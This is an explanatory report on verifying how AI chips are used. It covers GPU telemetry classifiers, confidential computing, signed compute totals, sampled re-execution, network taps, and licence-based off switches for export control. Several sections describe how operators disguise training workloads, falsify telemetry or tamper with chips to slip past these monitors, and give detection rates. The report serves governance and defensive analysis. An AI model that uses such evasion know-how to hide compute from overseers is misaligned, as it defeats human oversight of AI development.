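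Rahman and Tajdari got much better results with one reading per second because they used nine signals from each GPU and didn't rely on the rhythm alone. A GPU's average power and memory use are still informative when the individual training steps can't be seen. A dashboard that updates once a minute can therefore show when a job starts and stops and how heavily it uses the hardware, but not the steps within it.

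Sharing a GPU makes the readings harder to interpret because they usually describe the whole chip. If two programs run at once, the memory and power readings don't show how much each one used. Kimpson could detect training that shared a GPU with inference, whether training had a quarter, half or three-quarters of the time, but the detector already had recordings of that inference running alone. A neocloud that rented one GPU to two unfamiliar tenants would have a harder task.

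A user can also disguise a workload as something else. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. The classifier averaged 92.2% detection on families of disguise it hadn't seen. Its detection rate was between 43% and 87% on the hardest ones, which exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or higher, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data.

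Disguises also take extra time or computing power. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%. The most successful mixed small updates into a stream of inference, and their improved classifier detected it only 48–88% of the time. Adding a separate test for the dip in power during the optimiser step raised this to at least 98%.

Longer monitoring also makes disguised training easier to detect. In the facility simulation, the best disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings exposed 87% of the runs that used it. In a test on a small real model, the same disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93%. A developer could accept that increase more easily for a short run than for one that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

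These drawbacks apply only if the telemetry is genuine, because an operator who can falsify it doesn't have to change the work.

### Estimating total compute

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,024 H100s for 30 days. Each GPU can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the company achieves 40% of that peak on average. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so:

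total compute = GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × time

1,024 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about 1% of the 10²⁶ operations at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run. The company would need about 97,500 GPUs to reach that threshold in the same 30 days. Even a poor estimate could therefore show that this run was well below the threshold, but a much more accurate estimate would be needed to tell which side of the threshold a closer run was on.

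The hardest number to get from telemetry is the 40% utilisation, which in the formula means the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the job uses. The dashboard's utilisation reading shows the share of time in which the GPU was running anything, and it may be close to 100% for the same job. If the observer used a reading of 95% instead, the estimate would rise to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Tensor-core activity is a better guide, but it can also be too high because a cycle counts as active if any tensor core circuit is working.

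Peak speed also depends on the number format. On NVIDIA's older A100, it ranges from 19.5 trillion operations per second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers on the tensor cores. The agent's separate readings for different formats help the observer choose the right peak speed. The observer can't tell from these readings how many operations were useful, since a training program may repeat some calculations to save memory. The observer also can't tell whether the total belongs to one large model or to 20 smaller experiments.

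#### What power alone can show

A meter can measure a chip's power draw without access to the chip, but power draw alone gives only a rough estimate of how many operations the chip performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy an A100 used per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One joule could therefore supply anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

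Number format explained most of the variation. The values themselves also made a difference of up to about 1.9 times, because some make more of the chip's transistors switch than others. Multiplying zeros uses especially little power.

Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to calculate how much extra work a dishonest operator could hide behind a plausible power reading. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 116% of what the GPU could have done over the whole period in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.

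This figure is an upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. A schedule that the researchers constructed could hide at least 41%. With the strictest extra checks they considered, the limit fell to 5.9%. These include rerunning the declared work under the same conditions, which requires much more access than a power meter does.

The figures come from A100 GPUs in one computing centre, where the researchers could not fix the clock speed. Other chips may give different bounds. But a 25-fold range is too wide for power readings alone to enforce a precise compute limit against someone trying to cheat.

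### Estimating the size of a model

A GPU needs a model's parameters in memory to work on them efficiently, so memory use gives some indication of the model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 140 GB. That requires at least two 80 GB GPUs, plus some memory for the text the model is processing.

Training the same model takes much more memory. A common method needs 16 bytes per parameter:

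| Stored during training | Bytes per parameter | Total for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 16 bits | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients (the calculated changes) | 2 | 140 GB |
| A more precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 280 GB |
| Two running averages for the optimiser | 8 | 560 GB |
| **Total** | **16** | **1,120 GB** |

This is roughly 1.1 TB, or the full memory of 14 such GPUs, and it doesn't include the intermediate results of each training step.

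Working backwards from the memory reading to the model is much harder. A total of 1.12 TB could come from training a 70-billion-parameter model, running a 560-billion-parameter model, or running eight separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter one. The memory figure is not much use until the observer knows whether the job is training or inference.

Software that runs a model for users often reserves memory in advance, so the amount in use may not reveal the model's size. Suppose it reserves 90% of the memory on eight 80 GB GPUs. The dashboard would show 576 GB in use whether the model had 7 billion parameters or 70 billion. The observer could conclude only that a model stored at 16 bits had fewer than 288 billion parameters. Storing the parameters at lower precision, or keeping some of them in the server's main memory, would allow a larger model.

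If the observer does learn the model's size from another source, the compute estimate becomes more revealing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. In the earlier example, this gives:

(1.05 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 trillion tokens

A competitor would probably like to know how much text went into a rival's model, but the accuracy of that figure depends on the estimates of computing and parameter count. If the model actually had 35 billion parameters, the same amount of computing would cover 5 trillion tokens. The formula also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and health telemetry doesn't show what share they use.

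### Recognising the architecture

A classifier can sometimes use frequent sensor readings to identify a job's model architecture (how the model's layers are arranged and connected), if it was trained on examples of that architecture. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published records from 3,430 labelled training jobs on a research cluster with NVIDIA V100 GPUs. The jobs covered 26 types of neural network for images, language and graph-structured data.

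The classifiers received 60 seconds of data from seven GPU sensors measuring utilisation, memory, temperature and power, at about nine readings per second. The best traditional method identified the network type 93% of the time using a minute from the middle of the job. Its accuracy was only 82% using the first minute, probably because loading and preparing data looks similar for many networks.

The 93% result is good for a choice among 26 types, but the task was easier than it sounds because variants of one image network, U-Net, made up 42% of the jobs. Jobs that used several GPUs also produced several similar records, which could have raised the score if some were in the training set and others in the test set. More importantly, the classifier could choose only from its list of types, so it couldn't describe a new architecture. Telemetry from one modern language model may also look much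 like telemetry from another.

More detailed counters work better for identifying inference workloads, but collecting them slows the job considerably. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that identified families of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy from 24 performance counters. Collecting the counters added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally took one minute would take between 13 and 54, and a tenant would quickly notice the delay.

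Researchers have also recovered the structure of unknown networks from a GPU's magnetic field, from traffic between the chip and its memory, and from performance or energy counters, according to work cited in Kimpson and colleagues' study of covert compute. In some of these cases, the observer was another program on the same GPU. Sharing a GPU with a stranger may therefore reveal more about the design of a tenant's model than letting the neocloud collect health telemetry. These methods observe much finer detail than a health reading, which usually averages over many layers and requests.

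### Data, prompts and weights

NVIDIA's list of collected data doesn't include prompts, training data or model weights. The remaining worry is that someone might reconstruct them from other readings. This is physically conceivable because the A100 experiment showed that the values in a calculation affect how much energy it uses.

Some attacks recover content, but they need much more than health telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered model weights from physical emissions. They also cite two studies that reconstructed users' text from the routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, selected according to the text. To reconstruct the text, an observer would have to track which sub-networks processed individual tokens.

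Readings taken once a minute hold too little data to contain what users wrote. If a server with eight GPUs generates 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 60,000 tokens between readings. In the same period, the monitoring agent reports at most a few hundred numbers, most of them totals or averages. These can show, for example, that users were busy at 9 a.m.

Telemetry also can't show what a model is for. If two tenants train models of the same size and design, one on medical records and the other on malicious software, their GPUs could produce nearly identical readings. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to access the data or the model, or ask the tenants. This limits how far telemetry could support a rule against a particular use of AI.

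### What the combined records reveal

Telemetry can be commercially sensitive even if it includes no prompts or model weights. A GPU's serial number and IP address can tie it to a company and a region, and its usage history then shows what that company has been doing with the chip.

Suppose a rented cluster trains at full power for a month, stops twice after faults, and then switches to inference. Someone with its telemetry could work out how long the run took, how much the faults delayed it, and perhaps that a product launch is near. Telemetry from a whole neocloud could show how fast demand is growing and how many GPUs are idle. A large customer could use the number of idle GPUs to bargain for a lower price, and a rival could use it to decide where to compete.

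A chip vendor may have its own commercial reasons to look at usage data. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a vendor could use monitoring to enforce its terms of service. Some customers have breached NVIDIA's terms by buying large numbers of gaming GPUs for AI training, because they were cheaper than data-centre models. Better records would help NVIDIA find such customers and keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate. NVIDIA also operates its own cloud, so some of the neoclouds that send it usage data may be its competitors.

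Most of this information is commercial when the user is a large company, but it can also be personal when the user is a small laboratory or someone working alone. A hostname such as "marias-server" identifies its owner, an IP address may point to a home or small office, and a year of activity readings shows when that person usually works. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use poorly designed hardware monitoring for surveillance.

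Removing names from telemetry only partly protects users' privacy. Tang and colleagues published their cluster records after removing or anonymising all identifiable data, but a classifier could recognise the type of neural network in most of the labelled jobs. In a small department where only one person trains that type of network, a colleague could guess whose job it was.

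## Can an outsider check how chips are used without seeing the user's data?

A regulator could check a rule about large training runs with much less information than a monitoring dashboard shows. It could receive a single signed number, such as the total computing a chip has done in a month. No AI chip on sale produces such a total in a form that a dishonest owner couldn't falsify. Confidential computing, which is on sale, has a different purpose, hiding a tenant's data from the operator, but it already has several of the parts that a private report would need.

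### How confidential computing protects a job

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered confidential computing since the Hopper generation. The steps below are based on *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), with details that Gu and colleagues worked out on an H100.

1. The neocloud switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with matching features.
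2. The neocloud starts a confidential virtual machine for the tenant. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for the traffic between them.
4. The tenant's software checks the attestation evidence. If it passes, the tenant can release secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model's weights, and the GPU can start running programs.
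5. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory that the host can read but not decipher. Each message has a tag and a place in a count, so the receiver can reject altered or repeated messages.
6. When the tenant leaves, the system wipes the GPU's memory and destroys the keys.

The data is unencrypted inside the GPU's memory, but a hardware firewall blocks the host computer from accessing it. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading every address in the H100's control space, which holds its settings and status. About 8% of the addresses returned a value in normal mode, but only 0.02% (1,042 addresses) did in confidential mode. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 addresses do.

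Protection for groups of GPUs is newer. One tenant can use eight Hopper GPUs together in a protected mode, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic for up to eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page, Vera Rubin extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs.

Confidential mode also closes several ways of observing the chip. The GPU disables its performance counters, because detailed counts could show what a program is doing. It also shuts the debugging port and gives the baseboard management controller only anonymous health readings. Developers who need the counters can choose a mode that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. ACM Queue notes that this mode appears in the attestation report, so a tenant can refuse to send secrets to a machine using it.

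### What the operator and NVIDIA can still learn

With confidential computing, the neocloud still has its billing records and can measure the server's power draw and network traffic. A current probe on the power cable also works, since it needs nothing from the chip.

Traffic between the CPU and GPU also leaks some information. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of the accompanying metadata readable, so the host can see when the driver issues commands. Large memory transfers over this route also took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. Neither leak exposes prompts or weights. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata and disguising the timing.

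Because attestation relies on NVIDIA's servers, NVIDIA could also learn that a particular chip is starting a confidential session, and from which internet address.

Confidential mode may also interfere with NVIDIA's own monitoring. In this mode, the GPU works only with the driver in the tenant's virtual machine, so a host agent that relies on the driver would presumably have to run there, with the tenant's agreement. It is unclear how a neocloud that must enrol its GPUs in Fleet Intelligence would handle this.

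The CPU side has more serious weaknesses. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines that require firmware updates to fix. Because the virtual machine holds the tenant's data and has full control of the GPU, anyone who breaks into it also defeats the GPU's protection. NVIDIA says the system is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

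### What it costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports the most detailed measurements. It compares the same jobs run with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200 GPUs. Its authors work at Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

| Job | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
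| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | About 13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

Encryption hardly affects the arithmetic inside the chip, but it adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends the GPU a piece of work. In one test, producing each round of tokens took about 185 of these transfers, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the transfers avoids most of this delay. The slowdown in training is harder to remove because it comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

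NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives similar results for inference on the newer B300, with throughput losses of 1.0–7.5%.

These figures all come from single servers, but large training runs use many servers. On the tested system, confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. The study didn't measure the effect of this, so its training figures can't be applied to a run on 1,024 GPUs. A newer standard for connecting devices securely could restore direct transfers, but the CPU, the GPU and the network card would all have to support it.

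### A signed summary instead of raw data

Confidential computing tells the tenant about the machine but tells an outsider nothing about the job. O'Gara and colleagues describe how similar hardware could produce a report on the job itself. In their scheme for compute accounting:

1. A security module on the chip creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the chip, and the verifier receives the public key in advance.
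2. A meter on the chip counts something related to computing, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations or hours of activity.
3. The chip collects the count in a protected area, where other software can't alter it, and signs it with the private key.
4. The verifier uses the public key to check that the count came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

The verifier never receives the code, data or weights. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chip could sign a label, such as "training", instead of a number. They also suggest that an auditor could run a safety test on a model inside a protected area and receive only the score, or that a developer could prove whether a dataset went into a training run.

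A crude meter would be enough for many rules. Petrie, cited by O'Gara and colleagues, argues that clock cycles are relatively easy to count and hard to tamper with. A verifier can use the count to calculate the most arithmetic a chip could have done, though not how much useful arithmetic it did in each cycle. The 1,024 H100s in the earlier example could perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. That is under 3% of a 10²⁶ threshold, so the regulator would need no further details.

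The counts must also cover every chip. If the developer submitted reports from only 512 of the 1,024 GPUs, every signature would still be valid, but the total would be half the true figure. The verifier would need a list of the developer's chips and an account of each one's time, including idle time. The encrypted links between chips mentioned earlier could help complete that list.

The main engineering problem is building the meter. The easiest option is to adapt the counters already on the H100, but confidential mode disables them. To hide a tenant's work and still report its total compute, a chip would need a protected meter that could read the counters without exposing them to the host. This seems possible in principle, since a monthly total reveals far less than the detailed counts that worry NVIDIA. The guarantee processor described earlier could do the counting instead, but nobody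 has published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through it would slow the chip.

Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites a review that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would then take about four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Data centres will meanwhile fill up with chips that lack a meter.

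### Re-running parts of a training run

An outsider could also check a developer's records by repeating some of the work. O'Gara and colleagues cite Shavit's 2023 proposal for "training transcripts", which include snapshots of a model's weights saved during training.

To keep the weights private, the developer could give the verifier only a hash of each snapshot. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The developer would also provide hashes of the training data and program. Later, the verifier would pick a random pair of neighbouring snapshots. A trusted machine would load the first, repeat the declared training steps, and check that the result matched the hash of the second. If enough pairs passed this check, the verifier could calculate the total compute from the model's size and the amount of training data,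 without any meter on the chips.

Rounding makes it difficult to reproduce a training run exactly. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so an honest rerun on another machine can end with different weights. A verifier could accept small differences, but someone cheating could then hide changes small enough to be accepted.

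*OPEN-1B* (2026) reports a training run that avoids the problem. Its developers wrote a library that produces bit-for-bit identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. They published the training data and a snapshot from every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer. The main matrix calculations ran several times slower than with standard software, partly because the developers chose to train with 8-bit integers. A company would be reluctant to accept that slowdown on a large run.

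Open-1B also has no secrets to protect. A company that wanted to keep its weights private would need a checking facility that both it and the verifier trusted, perhaps one that uses confidential computing. This brings back the need for trustworthy chips, but only in that one small facility, not in every data centre.

### Re-running samples of inference

Repeating inference takes less computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that a verifier can reproduce a model's output exactly without slowing the original service. The operator has to record details such as the GPU model, the exact weights and the number of requests the GPU processed together. The software also has to avoid one class of operations whose order can vary from run to run. The verifier can then imitate the GPU's arithmetic on ordinary CPUs, and would need only tens to hundreds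 of them regardless of the service's size.

The number is so low because the verifier checks a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, then:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, a verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records, almost regardless of how many records there are. Such checks work well against large-scale cheating, since an operator who diverts a tenth of its computing to secret training can't easily explain the missing tenth. They are unlikely to find one forbidden request among a billion, and they can't detect work that the operator never recorded.

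### Tapping the network

Network taps could reveal unrecorded work by capturing everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on the data centre's network connections that hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks the result.

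The operator and the verifier don't need to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light, let the operator see everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only correct hashes leave the building. The gateway also rewrites the unused parts of each message and changes its timing, because an operator could use either to send out results secretly.

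This design conflicts with ordinary health monitoring. Rerunning a job can't reproduce its temperature, fan-speed and power readings, so an operator could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues propose rules that limit how much of this data may leave, which would restrict a service that sends readings to NVIDIA every minute.

The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Storage would add to this cost. They assume a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token it sends, so at a million tokens a second, the packaging alone would take up about 17 terabytes a day.

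The gateway can't stop secret work inside the data centre, but it can make it hard to get the results out. It also depends on physical monitoring to ensure there is no other connection. Taps inside the data centre would reveal more. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they would be very difficult to add between individual chips, where data moves at terabytes per second, and less difficult between servers, where the rate is around 100 gigabytes per second.

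### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a claim is true without revealing anything else, would remove the need for a trusted checking facility. A developer could publish a hash of its finished weights and prove that they came from a declared training program using less than a certain amount of computing. The verifier would check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the training.

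Producing the proof takes a lot of extra computing because it has to cover the individual operations. Ansari counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms, and O'Gara and colleagues list large-scale proofs across many GPUs as an open research question. A proof about one training run also can't show whether the developer kept a second run secret.

| Method | Stage in 2026 | Main cost | What the verifier has to trust |
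|---|---|---|---|
| Signed compute total | Design, no working prototype | New hardware or firmware, and years of development | The meter, the chip's private key and the list of chips |
| Re-running training segments | Demonstrated on an open model | Much slower arithmetic during training | The checking facility and the list of training runs |
| Re-running inference samples | Demonstrated on NVIDIA GPUs | Tens to hundreds of CPUs | The checking facility and the completeness of the records |
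| Network taps | Design for a gateway | Engineering work and storage | Physical monitoring of the site and the checking facility |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Research | Heavy extra computing, unknown for large runs | The mathematics, the checking software and the list of training runs |

### What a private report still gives away

Suppose each of the 1,024 GPUs sent the regulator a signed compute total every day. The regulator could see when the run started, when it stopped and how large it was, much as it could from ordinary telemetry, even though it would receive no code, data or weights.

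Reporting only a monthly total would hide most of the timing, and reporting only a signed statement that the run was below the threshold would also hide its exact size. The regulator would then have less to compare with other evidence, such as electricity bills, and would rely more on the chip's reports being accurate.

Customers' identities are harder to conceal. A compute threshold applies to a whole training run rather than a single chip, so someone has to add up the reports from all the chips that one developer used. At a neocloud, this means matching each chip's key to a tenant. If the developer split the run among three neoclouds, the regulator would have to combine their customer records to notice. Even that might not work between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a low rating to identifying training by the number of chips in a job,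 because a state is in effect a single customer and can divide a large job into small ones that look harmless.

The signature shows only which key signed the report, so a false total will pass the check if the owner has tampered with the meter or copied the private key. Confidential computing doesn't solve this, because it protects a tenant from the operator and doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. In a compliance check, the chip's owner is the one likely to cheat, and can keep the chip in a laboratory for months. Signed totals could therefore work fairly soon for neoclouds that want to prove their honesty to a regulator, but they would be weak evidence between rival states.

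A rival state would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single way of inspecting a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An independent measurement would help because it doesn't rely on the chip's signature. Kimpson, for example, used recordings of supply current to find hidden training. Ansari argues that perfect protection is unrealistic, so the standard should be hardware that shows signs of tampering, as in nuclear inspections. Inspectors would still have to visit the data centre to look for those signs.

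## How would a licence check or remote off switch work?

Some server hardware already does less if its owner hasn't paid for a licence. These checks protect the vendor's revenue, and most affected customers intend to pay. A licence check for export controls would have to work even when the owner wants to defeat it, so researchers have proposed moving the check from ordinary software into the chip's firmware or circuits.

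### Licences that servers already check

NVIDIA's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share one GPU, often for remote desktops and graphics workstations. The release 16 edition of the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes what happens to a virtual machine that can't get a licence. The machine starts at full capability and loses it in two stages. The last column covers programs that use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for general computing on GPUs, which much AI software relies on.

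| Time since the machine started | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stop working |

The restrictions end when the machine acquires a licence, according to NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference*.

NVIDIA enforces these limits in software. The virtual machine borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The customer can run the licence server. Some set-ups have no technical check, and only the contract obliges the customer to buy enough licences. On those machines, NVIDIA's status tool reports a valid licence even though the machine has never borrowed one.

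The guide covers graphics products. It mentions a separate licence for computing on virtual GPUs but doesn't explain how NVIDIA enforces it, so a tenant training a model might face different limits. The vGPU documentation that NVIDIA updated in November 2026 still included client licensing.

Intel On Demand is a similar product for processors. O'Gara and colleagues write that customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of the chip. Ansari reports that RAND compared Intel On Demand to offline licensing and considered it commercially viable. Neither Ansari nor O'Gara and colleagues specify whether the lock is in software, firmware or the chip's circuits.

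If a customer gets around a licence check, Intel or NVIDIA loses a licence fee, which limits how much protection is worth building. A smuggler who got around an export-control licence check would gain full use of chips that no legal seller could supply, and could afford a much more elaborate attack.

### Offline licensing

RAND researchers set out offline licensing for AI chips in a 2024 report. O'Gara and colleagues summarise the scheme as a licence, a meter and a throttle.

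The licence is a small signed file that sets how much work a chip may do, and it can name the one chip it applies to. The chip holds the licensing authority's public key, which can check a signature but can't create one, so the owner can't forge a licence. The meter tracks how much of the allowance is left. It could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. When the allowance runs out, the throttle cuts the chip's performance until the owner supplies a new licence. According to Ansari, RAND's version cuts the chip to 1% of its computing performance.

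The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can obtain the licence on another computer and copy it to the chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that the authority could normally renew licences automatically. The authority would refuse if, for example, someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country.

Suppose the authority issues 90-day licences, and smugglers divert 10,000 H100s the day after a renewal. The chips run at full speed for about 89 days. When the licences expire, the chips drop to 1% of full speed, and all 10,000 together do the work of about 100 chips at full speed.

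Those 89 days matter. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, as in the earlier example, they can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations before the licences expire. That is almost a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110. Repeating the same work at 1% speed would take more than 24 years. A shorter licence leaves the smugglers less time but means more renewals for everyone else:

| Licence length | Full speed left after diversion | Work that 10,000 H100s could do in that time | Renewals per chip per year |
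|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 89 days | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 |
| 30 days | 29 days | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 |
| 7 days | 6 days | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 52 |

These figures assume that the licence period counts calendar days, including time in transit. After a 30-day journey, the smugglers would have 59 days of full speed left on a 90-day licence.

Offline licensing also assumes that the authority finds out when chips have been moved. If the original buyer keeps applying for renewals as though the chips were still in the rack, the authority will keep granting them. The authority therefore needs inspections or location checks to know which renewals to refuse. Ansari describes a stricter variant, "region locking", which disables a chip if its location can't be verified.

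### A firmware version for chips already sold

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal form of offline licensing that a firmware update might add to existing chips. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries the regulator's signature, names this chip, and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
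3. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, adds the allowance to the meter and works normally.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle, the regular tick that paces the chip's circuits.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, it requests one and refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, it would last just under six days.

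Switching the chip off discards the rest of the current licence. Smugglers have to unplug a chip to move it, so under this design they would lose the 89 days in the earlier example. They could still use any spare licences stored with the chip. Petrie suggests that, to prevent owners from stockpiling licences, the regulator ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier ones before issuing more.

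For a licence check to work, the chip needs three security features. It must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, block a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check, and have some memory that the owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes the first two. Petrie infers that the H100 must have the third too, because it has to record the oldest firmware version it will accept.

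Whether the design is practical could depend on how much of that memory is free, which Petrie doesn't know. The memory consists of tiny fuses that the chip can blow only once, and Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds may be unused. If 50 are unused and each licence uses one, licences would have to last more than 36 days each to cover five years, and every restart would use up another fuse. The chip could instead request permission from the regulator each time it starts. It would then need no record of old licences, but it couldn't restart until the regulator replied.

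The owner also has to install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require this by law or make it a condition of buying more chips, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. An owner could then prove by attestation that a chip was running the new firmware. These measures would not work on chips that smugglers already had, since smugglers have no warranty to protect and no reason to update.

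In April 2024, Petrie made a rough estimate, without access to the chips' internal designs, that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, and NVIDIA has since argued publicly against kill switches, so the estimates remain untested on its chips.

### Off switches spread through the chip

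An attacker who defeats a chip's single firmware check unlocks the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of new chips.

Each check is a "security block" that controls a small operation the chip can't do without. One block might be responsible for part of the addition circuitry. Another might send data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If the blocks stop, the chip's calculations go wrong. The blocks get permission in this way:

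1. Each block generates a nonce.
2. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner forwards them to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce.
4. Each block checks its own licence and adds to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with every operation that the block permits. At zero, the block stops.

The allowance is also zero whenever the chip powers on. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks individually without damaging the circuits around them.

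Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight limit, because protection against side-channel attacks and deliberately induced faults takes extra circuitry. Blocks ten times as large would use 5% of the transistors, which a chip designer would notice. A designer could use fewer blocks, but then an attacker would have fewer to defeat.

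The nonces also have to leave the data centre, and stolen data could be hidden in a stream of random-looking numbers. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes, presumably per chip. Each nonce is 128 bits (16 bytes), so 10 kilobytes would cover only about 600 blocks. Ten thousand blocks would send 160 kilobytes at each renewal, which a network could easily carry but which would be awkward for a site that tries to let no data out.

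Flaws in the blocks could also stop a legitimate owner from using the chip. Chip companies already test many other small circuits to prevent such failures, and Petrie expects the same methods to work here. The paper presents a design and doesn't report a working block.

### Commands and expiring licences compared

A command sent over the internet could stop a chip almost at once, but it can't reach a disconnected server. Petrie therefore chose a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving.

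| | Online command | Licence check in firmware | Security blocks in silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no message from outside | The chip keeps working | The chip stops when its stored licences run out | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |
| Time needed to stop a connected chip | Seconds | Until the stored licences run out | Until the allowance runs out |
| Effect of unplugging the chip | None | It loses the current licence but keeps any spares | It loses the whole allowance |
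| Could existing chips have it? | Possibly, through firmware | Possibly, through firmware | No |
| Main weakness | The owner can disconnect the chip | One check protects the whole chip | It needs new chips, and nobody has published a test |

If the authority's servers go down for a month, chips that shut off only on command keep working, but chips that need licences stop one after another, including those of every law-abiding owner.

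### Four engineering problems

#### Physical tampering

Petrie acknowledges that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack by the chip's owner, but expects the equipment needed to be expensive and the attack to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

How much this matters depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three groups:

- **Commercial firms** would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or the licence rules. Signed firmware and secure start-up can deal with these attacks in principle.
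- **Well-funded groups outside government** could attack selected chips physically. Some of the tools are on general sale.
- **States** have laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits, but altering thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for them. Ansari considers it a more serious danger that a state could insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

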